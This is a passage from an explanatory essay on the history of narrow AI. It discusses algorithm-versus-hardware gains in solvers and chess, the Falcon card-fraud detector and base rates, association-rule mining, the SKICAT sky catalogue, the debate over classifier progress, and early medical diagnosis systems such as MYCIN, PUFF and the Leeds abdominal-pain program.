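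Speedups on individual problems varied widely around these averages. One test problem took 411 seconds with an old solver on an old machine and 0.03 seconds with a new solver on a new machine, mainly because the new solver had to examine only 915 subproblems instead of 687,056. Another problem, which needed only a short search even with the old solver, became only 33 times faster.

The factor of 50 also leaves out the most important change, because it covers only the problems that old solvers could finish within a day. In a standard collection of 240 problems, no old solver could solve 149 of them, even with a day on a modern computer. The new solvers needed 104 seconds on average. Koch and colleagues refused to turn this into a speedup, and showed how easily one could inflate such a figure. Counting each unsolved problem as taking exactly the time limit gives a speedup of 37 with a one-hour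 limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each as taking 10 times the 24-hour limit gives 1,647, and 100 times gives 8,125.

Faster computers alone would have made few of these problems practical to solve. In all their tests, Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought only those 14 under two hours. The rest of the hard problems needed better algorithms. Hardware may matter more again now. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers have begun to use graphics processors effectively for linear programming.

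### Are solvers typical?

Algorithms in general may have improved less than solvers, which attract attention partly because they have improved so much. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), which summarises a 2013 survey of six areas, makes this point about mixed-integer programming. It also reports that SAT solvers improved by only 5–15% a year in recent competitions, and that retrospective tests, which use problems chosen afterwards, show much faster progress. Overall, it estimates with low confidence that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware.

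In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this bias by starting from textbooks. They identified 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half had barely improved since their first algorithm appeared, while 14% had improved so much that previously hopeless problems became practical.

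The gain from a better algorithm often grows with the size of the problem. If one algorithm needs n² steps for n items and another needs n × log₂ n, the second is about 100 times faster for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. Sherry and Thompson found that 18% of the algorithm families had improved faster than hardware for problems with 1,000 items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

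These percentages don't transfer directly to narrow AI. Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the number of steps in the worst case. Clause learning would hardly register on this measure, because a solver that uses it can still take exponentially many steps on the worst formulas. The survey also covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which excludes most of machine learning. It does show that the pace of progress in solvers is a poor guide to how fast algorithms normally improve.

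### Deep Blue and the bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who published temporal difference learning in 1988, gives computing power a larger role. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Research projects are short, so researchers tend to treat computing power as fixed and build their own knowledge of the problem into the program. This helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use a lot of it overtakes the specialized program. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. One of his examples is speech recognition, where hidden Markov models beat programs built on human knowledge of speech.

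Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in 1997. Such a program explores its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on. It scores each position it reaches with a formula called an evaluation function, then works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. Sutton writes that most computer chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed to lose to a simpler approach based on search.

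But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that its evaluation function recognised over 8,000 features of a position, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king. An earlier version, which lost to Kasparov in 1996, had about 6,400. After that loss, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent the vast majority of its time before the rematch on the evaluation function. It also more than doubled the number of chips, so the two matches don't show which change made the difference. Still, the team clearly put chess knowledge ahead of chip speed. Slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, include the line "Chip speed is secondary" and the aim of including every evaluation term found in chess books.

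Deep Blue's special hardware also let it use more chess knowledge without slowing its search. In an ordinary chess program, each new feature takes time to compute, so a better evaluation function can slow the search enough to make the program play worse. Deep Blue's chips computed the evaluation function in a fixed time, however many of the built-in features mattered. As with the SAT solvers, it makes little sense to credit the progress to a single cause.

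Michael Nielsen, who described himself as a non-expert outsider, replied to Sutton that Deep Blue was a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. One of his examples is a rule for valuing rooks, which control the open squares in front of them. If a pawn blocked the rook but might soon move aside by capturing an enemy pawn, the program gave the rook about half the value it would have with no pawn there. Deep Blue's builders considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

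Nielsen accepted that later programs support Sutton. AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. His main objection was that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no date. He guessed, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. Nielsen also quoted Danilo Rezende, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who thought Sutton's lesson applies mostly where knowledge of the problem is weak or hard to express mathematically. In some areas of physics, for example, building known symmetries into a learning system helps a great deal.

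The solver experiments fit part of Sutton's argument. Clause learning contains no knowledge about airfields or circuits. It is a better general search method, the kind of advance Sutton would welcome, and it let solvers gain much more from faster machines. But people had to invent it, and the results of Knuth's backtracking solver show that cheaper computation would not have replaced it. The objection about timing also matters for the history of narrow AI, because even if Sutton is entirely right about the long run, a company or an army that needed a working system in 1995 would still have done well to build in what its experts knew.

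### Systems limited by data or people

All these measurements concern fully specified problems, but many narrow AI systems had to learn from incomplete or incorrect records. If a bank has labelled some fraudulent payments as legitimate, a faster computer will fit a model to the same mistakes sooner. Measuring progress in such a system would require varying the data as well as the computer and the algorithm, and old datasets are often harder to recover than old programs.

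Such an experiment might well show a larger contribution from hardware. The time-leap experiment gave every solver the same formulas and the same 512 megabytes of memory, so it could not measure the value of cheap storage and networks, which let organisations collect far more data. Such hardware can improve a system's accuracy without making any algorithm run faster.

Faster computers also help less when people do most of the work. Suppose a planner spends two hours of an eight-hour day waiting for a computer and six hours choosing options and discussing them. A computer 1,000 times faster would cut the day to just over six hours, saving about a quarter of the time. A better display could save more if it shortened the other six hours. DART's workstations may have reduced both the waiting and the human work, but solver benchmarks can't measure the reduction in human work.

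## Why did data mining succeed in business and science?

Data mining did best where an organisation already had the records it needed, soon found out which predictions were right, and could estimate what its mistakes cost. Card fraud detection met all three conditions. The choice of algorithm probably mattered less, though statisticians disagree about how much less.

### How Falcon scored a card payment

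The San Diego company HNC introduced Falcon, a program for detecting fraudulent card payments, in September 1992. HNC's founders had become interested in neural networks while working at the defence contractor TRW and went looking for commercial uses, according to a webcast transcript filed by Fair Isaac (2002), which bought HNC.

HNC applied for a patent on a fraud detector the month it released Falcon, so the patent probably describes Falcon or something close to it. In the patent, *Fraud detection using predictive modeling*, Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues explain that card issuers had mostly waited for customers to report a lost card. Some also used simple rules with a few thresholds, which might flag any account with ten purchases and $1,000 of spending in a day. Such rules miss suspicious combinations of purchase and customer. Spending $900 on jewellery may be normal for one customer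 but alarming for another who uses the card only for petrol.

The new system condensed each customer's history into a short profile, made up largely of moving averages. In the version with monthly updates, once a profile was six months old, the latest month got a weight of one sixth:

new average = 5/6 × old average + 1/6 × latest month

If a customer who averages $600 a month spends $1,200, the average stored in the customer's profile rises to $700. The computer could fetch this one record much faster than months of transactions, which made it possible to score a payment before approving it. KDnuggets' *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (2014), an insider's account, lists such profiles among the main innovations in fraud detection.

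The system then compared the profile with the current payment and the past week's activity to produce "derived variables", which predict fraud better than the raw records. These variables included the amount spent that day in each category of shop, the times of day when the customer usually shopped, and whether a category had a high fraud rate.

These variables went into a neural network, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. HNC trained the network by backpropagation on up to two years of past transactions, with a list of which accounts had suffered fraud and when. Because fraud is rare, the training data included every account with fraud but only about ten accounts without fraud for each one. The training method also penalised large weights and removed those that shrank almost to zero. This kept the network small and made it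 less likely to memorise chance patterns in the data.

The network produced a fraud score, and if the score exceeded a cutoff, the real-time version could have the payment blocked. Slower versions flagged the account afterwards, so at least one fraudulent payment went through. Flagged accounts went into a queue for analysts, whose screens showed the score, the main reasons for it, six months of transactions, and the customer's phone number with the best time to call. The system also tracked how much fraud it caught and how many false alarms it raised, and when its performance fell too far, it signalled that a new model was needed.

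### Why a detector that is usually wrong can pay

Suppose a bank screens 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. The detector catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate payments. It therefore raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones, and the share of alarms that are right is

80 ÷ (80 + 999) ≈ 7%

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) shows that if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a detector that correctly classifies 99% of legitimate payments and 99% of fraudulent ones would still be wrong in about 91 of every 100 alarms. Most alarms are false because legitimate payments are so much more common. The assumed fraud rate is realistic, as the paper cites an estimate that about one card payment in 1,200 was fraudulent.

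Ordinary accuracy is a useless measure here. The detector in the example makes 1,019 mistakes, including the 20 frauds it misses. A program that approved every payment would catch no fraud, but it would make only 100 mistakes and be 99.9% accurate.

The bank cares about money, so it needs to know what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a review costs $3 and catching a fraud saves $200 on average. The 1,079 reviews cost $3,237 and save $16,000. The bank could also raise the cutoff. Suppose the detector would then catch 60 frauds and raise 200 false alarms:

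| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 200 |
| Alarms that are right | 7% | 23% |
| Net gain | $12,763 | $11,220 |
| Net gain if each false alarm also costs $10 in lost goodwill | $2,773 | $9,220 |

If reviewing alarms costs little and customers tolerate false ones, a bank does better with the detector whose alarms are wrong 93% of the time. A bank that loses customers over false alarms should raise the cutoff. Both banks can use the same network, since only the cutoff has to change.

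### What Falcon saved

The published savings come from banks and vendors. In 1993 Colonial National Bank said Falcon had reduced its losses from counterfeit cards and cards that never reached the customer by "as much as 50%", according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*. The figure covers only two kinds of fraud, and "as much as" suggests 50% was the best result.

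The same article gives more detail about Mellon Bank, which used a rival neural network from a company called Nestor. Mellon's investigators were catching four fraud cases a day, 28 times the previous rate, implying that they had been catching about one a week. They had also cut their follow-up calls to about 120. If that figure is also daily, about 3% of the calls found a fraud, even lower than the 7% in the example. Mellon forecast that its fraud losses would fall by 40% that year.

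HNC claimed that Falcon reduced fraud losses by 20–30% compared with other techniques, as American Banker's *Canada Trust Co signs pact to use HNC system for fighting card fraud* reported. FICO, as Fair Isaac is now called, says fraud losses at UBS Card Center have fallen to a tenth of their previous level since it began using Falcon in 1999. Card issuers introduced other defences over those years, such as chip cards, so Falcon can't account for the whole drop.

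No independent study seems to have checked any of these figures. Bolton and Hand explain that this is hard because banks don't release their data, and publishing the details of a detector would help criminals evade it. Card fraud losses in the United Kingdom rose from £122 million in 1997 to £293 million in 2000, but they might have risen faster without detectors, so national totals don't settle the question either. A bank could have measured a detector's effect by leaving a random sample of accounts on its old system for a few months and comparing the losses.

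The evidence that banks used Falcon routinely is much stronger. Falcon was monitoring over 70 million accounts for 24 American card issuers when Canada Trust signed up. By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*, and by 2002 it covered over 400 million cards. Banks could see their own fraud losses and would have had little reason to keep paying for a system that didn't reduce them. Falcon therefore very likely saved money, but its wide use doesn't show how much.

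### Association rules: patterns without a decision

Shops also had large databases of transactions, but the patterns in them were harder to turn into money. An association rule has the form "customers who buy X also tend to buy Y". Two numbers describe it. Its support is the share of all baskets that contain both X and Y. Its confidence is the share of baskets with X that also contain Y. Suppose a shop has five baskets:

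- bread, butter, jam
- bread, butter
- bread, butter, milk
- bread, milk
- jam, tea

The rule "butter → bread" has a support of 60% (3/5) and a confidence of 100% (3/3). The reverse rule, "bread → butter", has the same support but a confidence of 75% (3/4).

The difficulty is the number of combinations. A shop with 1,000 products has about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million possible triples. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) introduced the method now known as Apriori, which avoids counting most of these combinations. It relies on the fact that a set of items can't appear in more baskets than any of its subsets. If a pair is rare, every triple that contains it must be at least as rare.

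Suppose the shop wants sets that appear in at least two of the five baskets. Apriori works up from single items:

1. It counts each item. Tea appears only once, so the program drops it, along with every larger set that contains tea.
2. It counts the six pairs of the remaining items. Only bread with butter (three baskets) and bread with milk (two) are frequent enough.
3. The obvious triple to try next is bread, butter and milk. But this contains the pair butter and milk, which appears only once, so the program rejects the triple without counting it. Every other triple fails in the same way.

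The program has counted 11 of the 31 possible sets. With thousands of products, skipping sets this way can make an otherwise infeasible search feasible. Agrawal and Srikant found that their algorithms were about three times faster than earlier ones on small problems and more than ten times faster on large ones.

These results show that the search was fast, but not that the rules were useful to a shop. "Milk → bread" has a confidence of 100% in the example, but it is based on only two baskets, and 80% of customers buy bread anyway. Even with a reliable rule, the manager still has to decide what to do. Putting butter next to the bread might sell more butter, while putting it at the far end of the shop might lead customers past other goods. Records of earlier purchases can't show which would earn more, so the manager would have to try both. By contrast, the action to take on a fraud score is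 obvious, and calling the customer usually shows whether the score was right.

### SKICAT: a catalogue of the sky

Astronomers used data mining on a problem where no money was at stake. The Second Palomar Observatory Sky Survey photographed the northern sky on glass plates, which produced about three terabytes of digital images. They needed a catalogue that classified each object as a star, a galaxy or an artifact of the equipment. *SKICAT*, a paper named after the program that did this, puts the number of objects at around half a billion, far too many for people to sort by eye.

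SKICAT first found the objects and measured basic features of each. It adjusted these features for differences in blurring between and within plates, so that a rule learned on one plate would work on another. It then classified the objects with decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the features, with each result determining the next test. A learning algorithm derived the tests from examples with known classes.

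*Cataloging the northern sky using a new generation of software technology* explains that the known classes came from images of parts of the sky taken with electronic detectors (CCDs). These images were generally sharper than the plates, so an object that was a vague smudge on a plate might be clearly a galaxy in the CCD image. The program could therefore learn to classify objects on the plates that were too faint for astronomers to classify there by eye. Its developers reported an accuracy of about 94% on these objects.

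This was a scientific gain because it made many more objects usable. But base rates matter here too, since the developers expected about 500 million stars and only 50 million galaxies. If the program classified 94% of each correctly and mistook the rest for the other, it would correctly label 47 million galaxies but also label 30 million stars as galaxies. Only 61% of the objects catalogued as galaxies would be galaxies. This is only an illustration, since the actual error rates probably differed between the classes, but it shows why an astronomer would need more than a single overall accuracy figure.

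### Data, outcomes, prices and storage

Card issuers and shops had already paid for their data, because they needed transaction records to run their businesses. This made data mining cheap to try, but nobody had designed the records for it. The astronomers had to take extra images to get reliable labels. Existing data therefore helps explain why data mining spread so quickly in business, but it wasn't essential to success.

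Finding out the right answers seems to have mattered more. Banks also wanted to detect money laundering, and they had similar computers and plenty of transfer records. But Bolton and Hand point out that card fraud comes to light fairly early, while it can take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme, and many such transfers are never discovered. This left few reliable examples to learn from. The US Treasury's system for detecting laundering relied on rules and combined their evidence by simple Bayesian updating, much as PROSPECTOR had done for ore. The comparison with card fraud is imperfect, since a single laundered transfer usually looks innocent and launderers are often highly professional, but it suggests that large databases were not enough without known outcomes.

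Businesses were willing to use an imperfect detector because they could put a price on each decision. A bank could use those prices to choose a cutoff and judge whether the system was worth keeping. SKICAT shows that data mining could succeed without such prices, as long as the results were accurate enough for the users' purpose.

Cheap storage was necessary for all three applications, but its contribution is hard to measure. HNC's training data and SKICAT's three terabytes of images would have been much less practical to keep a decade or two earlier. Even with cheap storage, HNC had to condense each customer's history into one record because fetching the full history took too long.

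### Was progress in classifiers an illusion?

None of these causes involves a better learning algorithm. David Hand, a statistician who had worked extensively on credit scoring, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that better algorithms had contributed less than people thought. He accepted that there had been real advances in theory, but thought that much of the reported gain would disappear in practice.

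His first argument was that simple methods already achieve most of what is possible. He took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936 and separates classes using a weighted sum of the variables, with the best published result for each dataset. As a baseline he used the rule of always guessing the most common class. The simple method achieved between 85% and 100% of the possible improvement over this baseline. Four of the datasets show the range:

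| Task | Baseline error | Linear error | Best error | Share of gain from linear method | Linear error ÷ best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Hand also argued that the small remaining gain often depends on details that change. Using data on 92,258 personal loans from a British bank, he trained a linear model and a decision tree on early customers and tested them on later ones. The tree was better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank could not have collected all the outcomes it needed for training and put the tree into use until about then.

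He added several other reasons for doubt. Lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, so their data comes from a distorted sample. The definition of a "bad" customer, such as one who is three months behind with payments, is partly arbitrary and may change. Researchers who invent a method usually know how to get the best out of it, which biases their comparisons with older methods.

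Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed with most of these premises but not with the conclusion. He compared the numbers of errors in the same results, as in the last column of the table. On six of the ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on the image regions it made nearly six times as many. Friedman wrote that if a program for reading postcodes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. He also pointed out that most modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data. A user who expects the population to change can choose a looser fit, and there is no reason to think that an older method happens to be loose by the right amount.

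Others took positions in between. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, supported Hand, drawing on experience in credit scoring. When a lender starts using a new credit model, the oldest data behind it is commonly three years old, and the lender may then keep the model for another three years or more. Lenders also have to justify each variable they use, which is easier with a simple model. As a compromise, Gayler suggested fitting a linear model first, then using a tree to predict only what the linear model gets wrong. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave more evidence for simple rules, but also described a way to compare classifiers even when the costs of errors are unknown, which weakens one of Hand's reasons for ignoring small differences. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected Hand to provide more real examples of complex models failing.

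Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied to Stine that for any example Hand gave, a critic could build a more elaborate model that allowed for the problem. He conceded that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for postcodes, which change little over time, and said that he and Friedman might be describing the same situation, one pessimistically and the other optimistically. They disagreed partly because Friedman had science and engineering applications in mind, while Hand was thinking of credit and fraud.

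Friedman's reply seems right about classifiers in general, and deep learning later produced large gains in recognising images and speech. Hand had not ruled this out, and guessed that the next big advance would come from more powerful storage and processing. Hand's argument is strongest for lending, where outcomes arrive late and the population changes in the meantime.

SKICAT, an example from outside finance, gives some support to Hand's view. Its developers tried neural networks and found that they were no more accurate than decision trees, took longer to train and were harder to interpret. Drift can't explain this result, because the stars had not changed in the meantime. The decision trees may have already captured nearly all the useful information in the measured features.

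Falcon is harder to judge. Fraud patterns change, partly because criminals adapt, but banks hear about card fraud early enough to retrain a model much sooner than a lender can. A more flexible model could therefore have kept its advantage. HNC's figure of 20–30% doesn't show whether it did, because the other techniques may have lacked Falcon's customer profiles as well as its neural network. A fair test would give a simple linear model the same derived variables and compare the losses, but nobody seems to have published one. The patent allows any type of predictive model in place of the neural network.

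## Did medical diagnosis systems succeed?

Several early diagnosis programs matched specialists in tests, but few became part of routine care. Only a British system for abdominal pain has good evidence that patients did better after doctors started using it. It is much harder to tell whether a diagnosis program has helped a patient than whether a fraud alarm was right, because a bank usually finds out within weeks and can count the money.

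Surveys of the field can give a rosier impression. Belle, Kon and Najarian (2013), in *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, write of "wide acknowledgment" that such systems have improved doctors' performance and patients' outcomes. The record of some of the best-known ones is mixed:

| System | Task | Accuracy in tests | Routine use | Money saved | Patients' outcomes |
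|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Choosing antibiotics | Level with specialists | None | None | Unknown |
| PUFF | Interpreting lung tests | Close to specialists | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leeds system | Diagnosing abdominal pain | Above senior doctors | Yes | Developers' estimate only | Better, but the cause is unclear |
| INTERNIST-1 and QMR | Diagnosis across internal medicine | Below specialists | QMR only | Unknown | Unknown |
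| Pathfinder | Diagnosing lymph-node disease | Close to its own expert | Commercial version | Unknown | Unknown |
| Computer-aided mammography | Finding breast cancer | Mixed | Very wide | None, it added costs | No benefit found |

### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

A Stanford team built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and, later, meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN had to work out which organisms were likely and find drugs that would cover them. The original version had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe in *Details of the Consultation System*.

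MYCIN worked mainly by backward chaining, which means starting from a goal and looking for rules that could establish it. A consultation might go like this:

1. The goal rule is that if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, MYCIN should list the suitable drugs and choose the best. MYCIN doesn't yet have the facts to apply this rule, so it looks for other rules that could supply them.
2. Under one such rule, an organism needs treatment if it is causing significant disease. MYCIN has no organisms on file, so it asks the doctor whether any have grown in the patient's cultures. The doctor enters one.
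3. Under another rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks. The doctor answers that it came from the blood, which is normally sterile.
4. MYCIN now needs the organism's identity. It asks the doctor first, in case the laboratory already has the answer. The doctor doesn't know, so MYCIN tries its rules for identifying organisms.

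One of these rules is:

If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is the rule's certainty factor, and each fact about the patient has a certainty factor too. Suppose these are 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for aerobic growth. The rule needs all three facts, so MYCIN takes the lowest figure and multiplies it by the rule's own:

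0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If another rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, MYCIN combines the two with the formula X + Y(1 − X):

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

The new evidence removes half of the remaining doubt. The total can never exceed 1, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. But as with PROSPECTOR's odds, the formula counts the same evidence twice if the two rules depend on related facts.

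To choose a drug, MYCIN looked up how often each one had worked in laboratory tests on samples from Stanford Hospital. For the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, the figure was 96% for gentamicin and 65% for carbenicillin. It then checked for reasons not to use a drug, such as allergies, and looked for one drug that covered several of the likely organisms.

Backward chaining limited MYCIN to questions that could affect its advice, and the doctor could ask why it needed a fact. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, by MYCIN's developers, explains that they chose this method largely so that the program wouldn't have to understand free English. But a doctor who had noticed something crucial had to wait until MYCIN asked about it.

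### MYCIN against the specialists

The developers formally tested MYCIN's advice three times. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another account by the developers, reports that experts approved of about 75% of the advice in the first two tests. That figure was hard to interpret because the experts knew they were judging a computer, which may have made them stricter, and because nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored.

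The third test solved both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe how a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the expert thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

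| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most experts (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
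| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only by two ratings out of 80. Its treatments and the ones actually given satisfied most experts in the same number of cases. The hospital's doctors did this by prescribing heavily, however. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN covered every treatable organism with fewer drugs.

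Scores were low all round partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the judges. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. The test showed that MYCIN could choose antibiotics for meningitis about as well as specialists could, but ten cases are too few to rank it above them. Everyone also worked from a summary that a physician had already prepared, so the test didn't show how well MYCIN would do with a busy doctor typing in the facts.

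### Why hospitals didn't use MYCIN

MYCIN's developers planned to try it on the wards but never did, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, their closing review of the project. They expected doctors to reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

MYCIN's developers thought most doctors were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics and would not seek help. A doctor who did want help would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results already on other Stanford computers. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The team also had trouble getting money to extend a program that already worked. Two of its medical experts were leaving Stanford, and its computer scientists had become more interested in fixing MYCIN's design in a new system.

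Work on MYCIN stopped in 1978. Over the next five years, new antibiotics changed the treatment of many common infections, and much of MYCIN's knowledge went out of date. A hospital that had adopted it would have needed someone to keep revising its rules.

ONCOCIN, the team's next system, provides some support for this explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and the Stanford oncology clinic began using it on a limited basis in May 1981. Doctors there already had to fill in a form at each visit. With ONCOCIN they entered the same information on a screen that looked like the form. This took five to seven minutes, and the program worked out a treatment plan as they typed.

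### PUFF: a narrow task in the right place

PUFF interpreted lung-function tests at a hospital in San Francisco. Its developers built it in the late 1970s with EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without the medical knowledge. A typical inference in this field is a simple comparison of the air a patient breathes out in the first second with the total. If a patient breathes out four litres in total but only two in the first second, the ratio is 50%. Healthy adults usually manage at least 70%, so the result suggests an obstructive disease such as asthma or emphysema.

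*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) compared the program's diagnoses with those of two specialists. The program agreed 96% of the time with the specialist who had supplied its rules and 89% with the other. The two specialists agreed with each other 92% of the time. The hospital put a rewritten version on the laboratory's computer, where it drafted a report for each patient. A physician checked the reports and signed about 85% without changes.

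MYCIN's developers later wrote that a suitable problem for such systems has a fixed list of possible conclusions, uses one snapshot of data, and needs only a limited vocabulary. PUFF's task fits this description very well, but MYCIN's fits it fairly well too, so narrowness alone can't explain why only PUFF entered routine use. PUFF had other advantages. The laboratory already produced most of the numbers it needed, someone had to write the report anyway, and a doctor could easily ignore a bad draft.

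PUFF therefore succeeded in that it was accurate and routinely used. The rate at which physicians signed its reports is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, since a busy physician may sign a report that is merely good enough. It also doesn't show whether patients got better treatment.

### The Leeds system

At the University of Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. Surgeons treating this pain mainly have to decide whether to operate. If they wait too long, an inflamed appendix may burst, but if they operate on everyone, many patients will have surgery they don't need.

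The program used a method called simple Bayes. It started with how common each disease was, then multiplied this by how often each of the patient's symptoms occurs in people with that disease. The method assumes that symptoms are independent of one another once the disease is known, which is rarely quite true. The probabilities came from earlier patients' records. When the Leeds team used doctors' estimates instead, the program became less accurate.

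*Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported a first trial of a diagnostic program on 304 patients. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. A follow-up in 1974 found that the doctors had improved during the trial. The share of inflamed appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose again after the trial ended.

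The later trial was much larger. Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied 16,737 patients at eight centres. After the system arrived:

- doctors' initial diagnoses were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.6%
- the share of appendixes that burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%
- the number of unnecessary operations fell by almost half
- deaths fell by 22%

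The team estimated that the National Health Service could save over £5 million a year in direct costs by using the system everywhere.

These results are impressive, and they concern patient outcomes, which no test of MYCIN or PUFF measured. But the trial compared hospitals before and after the change and did not assign patients at random, so other improvements in care could have contributed. Besides the program, the system included a standard form that doctors had to fill in for every patient, which made them ask the same questions each time, and it gave them feedback on their accuracy.

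In *How does computer-aided diagnosis improve the management of acute abdominal pain?*, Wellwood and colleagues (1992) tried to separate these effects in a controlled trial at a London hospital. The forms improved junior doctors' decisions, but the computer's diagnosis added little. The Leeds system probably did help patients, but much of the benefit may have come from the paper forms. The probabilities also transferred poorly to other places. When doctors in Copenhagen tried the program on their own patients, it was much less accurate than in Leeds.

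### INTERNIST-1 and QMR: the cost of breadth

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was intended to cover all of internal medicine, and by 1982 it had taken 15 person-years of work. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes the scoring scheme used by INTERNIST-1 and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR). Every link between a finding and a disease had two numbers. The "evoking strength" measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease, and the "frequency" measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an "import", which was low if a trivial illness could explain it, as a cold can explain a headache. The program combined these numbers into a score for each disease.

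Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print found 35. This was a respectable result for such a broad program. But a consultation could take 90 minutes, and INTERNIST-1 was only ever used for research and teaching.

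Two of its developers, Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, came to think its whole approach was mistaken. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they criticised programs that treat the doctor as a passive observer who types in the facts and waits for a verdict. The doctor has seen the patient, knows things the program cannot represent, and can easily discard a silly suggestion. They wanted programs that leave the doctor in charge and help with whichever step is difficult. QMR, which ran on a personal computer, could work this way. For example, a doctor could look up the typical findings in a disease or ask which diseases would explain an odd pair of symptoms.

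*Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner et al., 1994) tested QMR and three competitors, Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases. Depending on the program, they listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, and on average only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts hadn't thought of but agreed were relevant.

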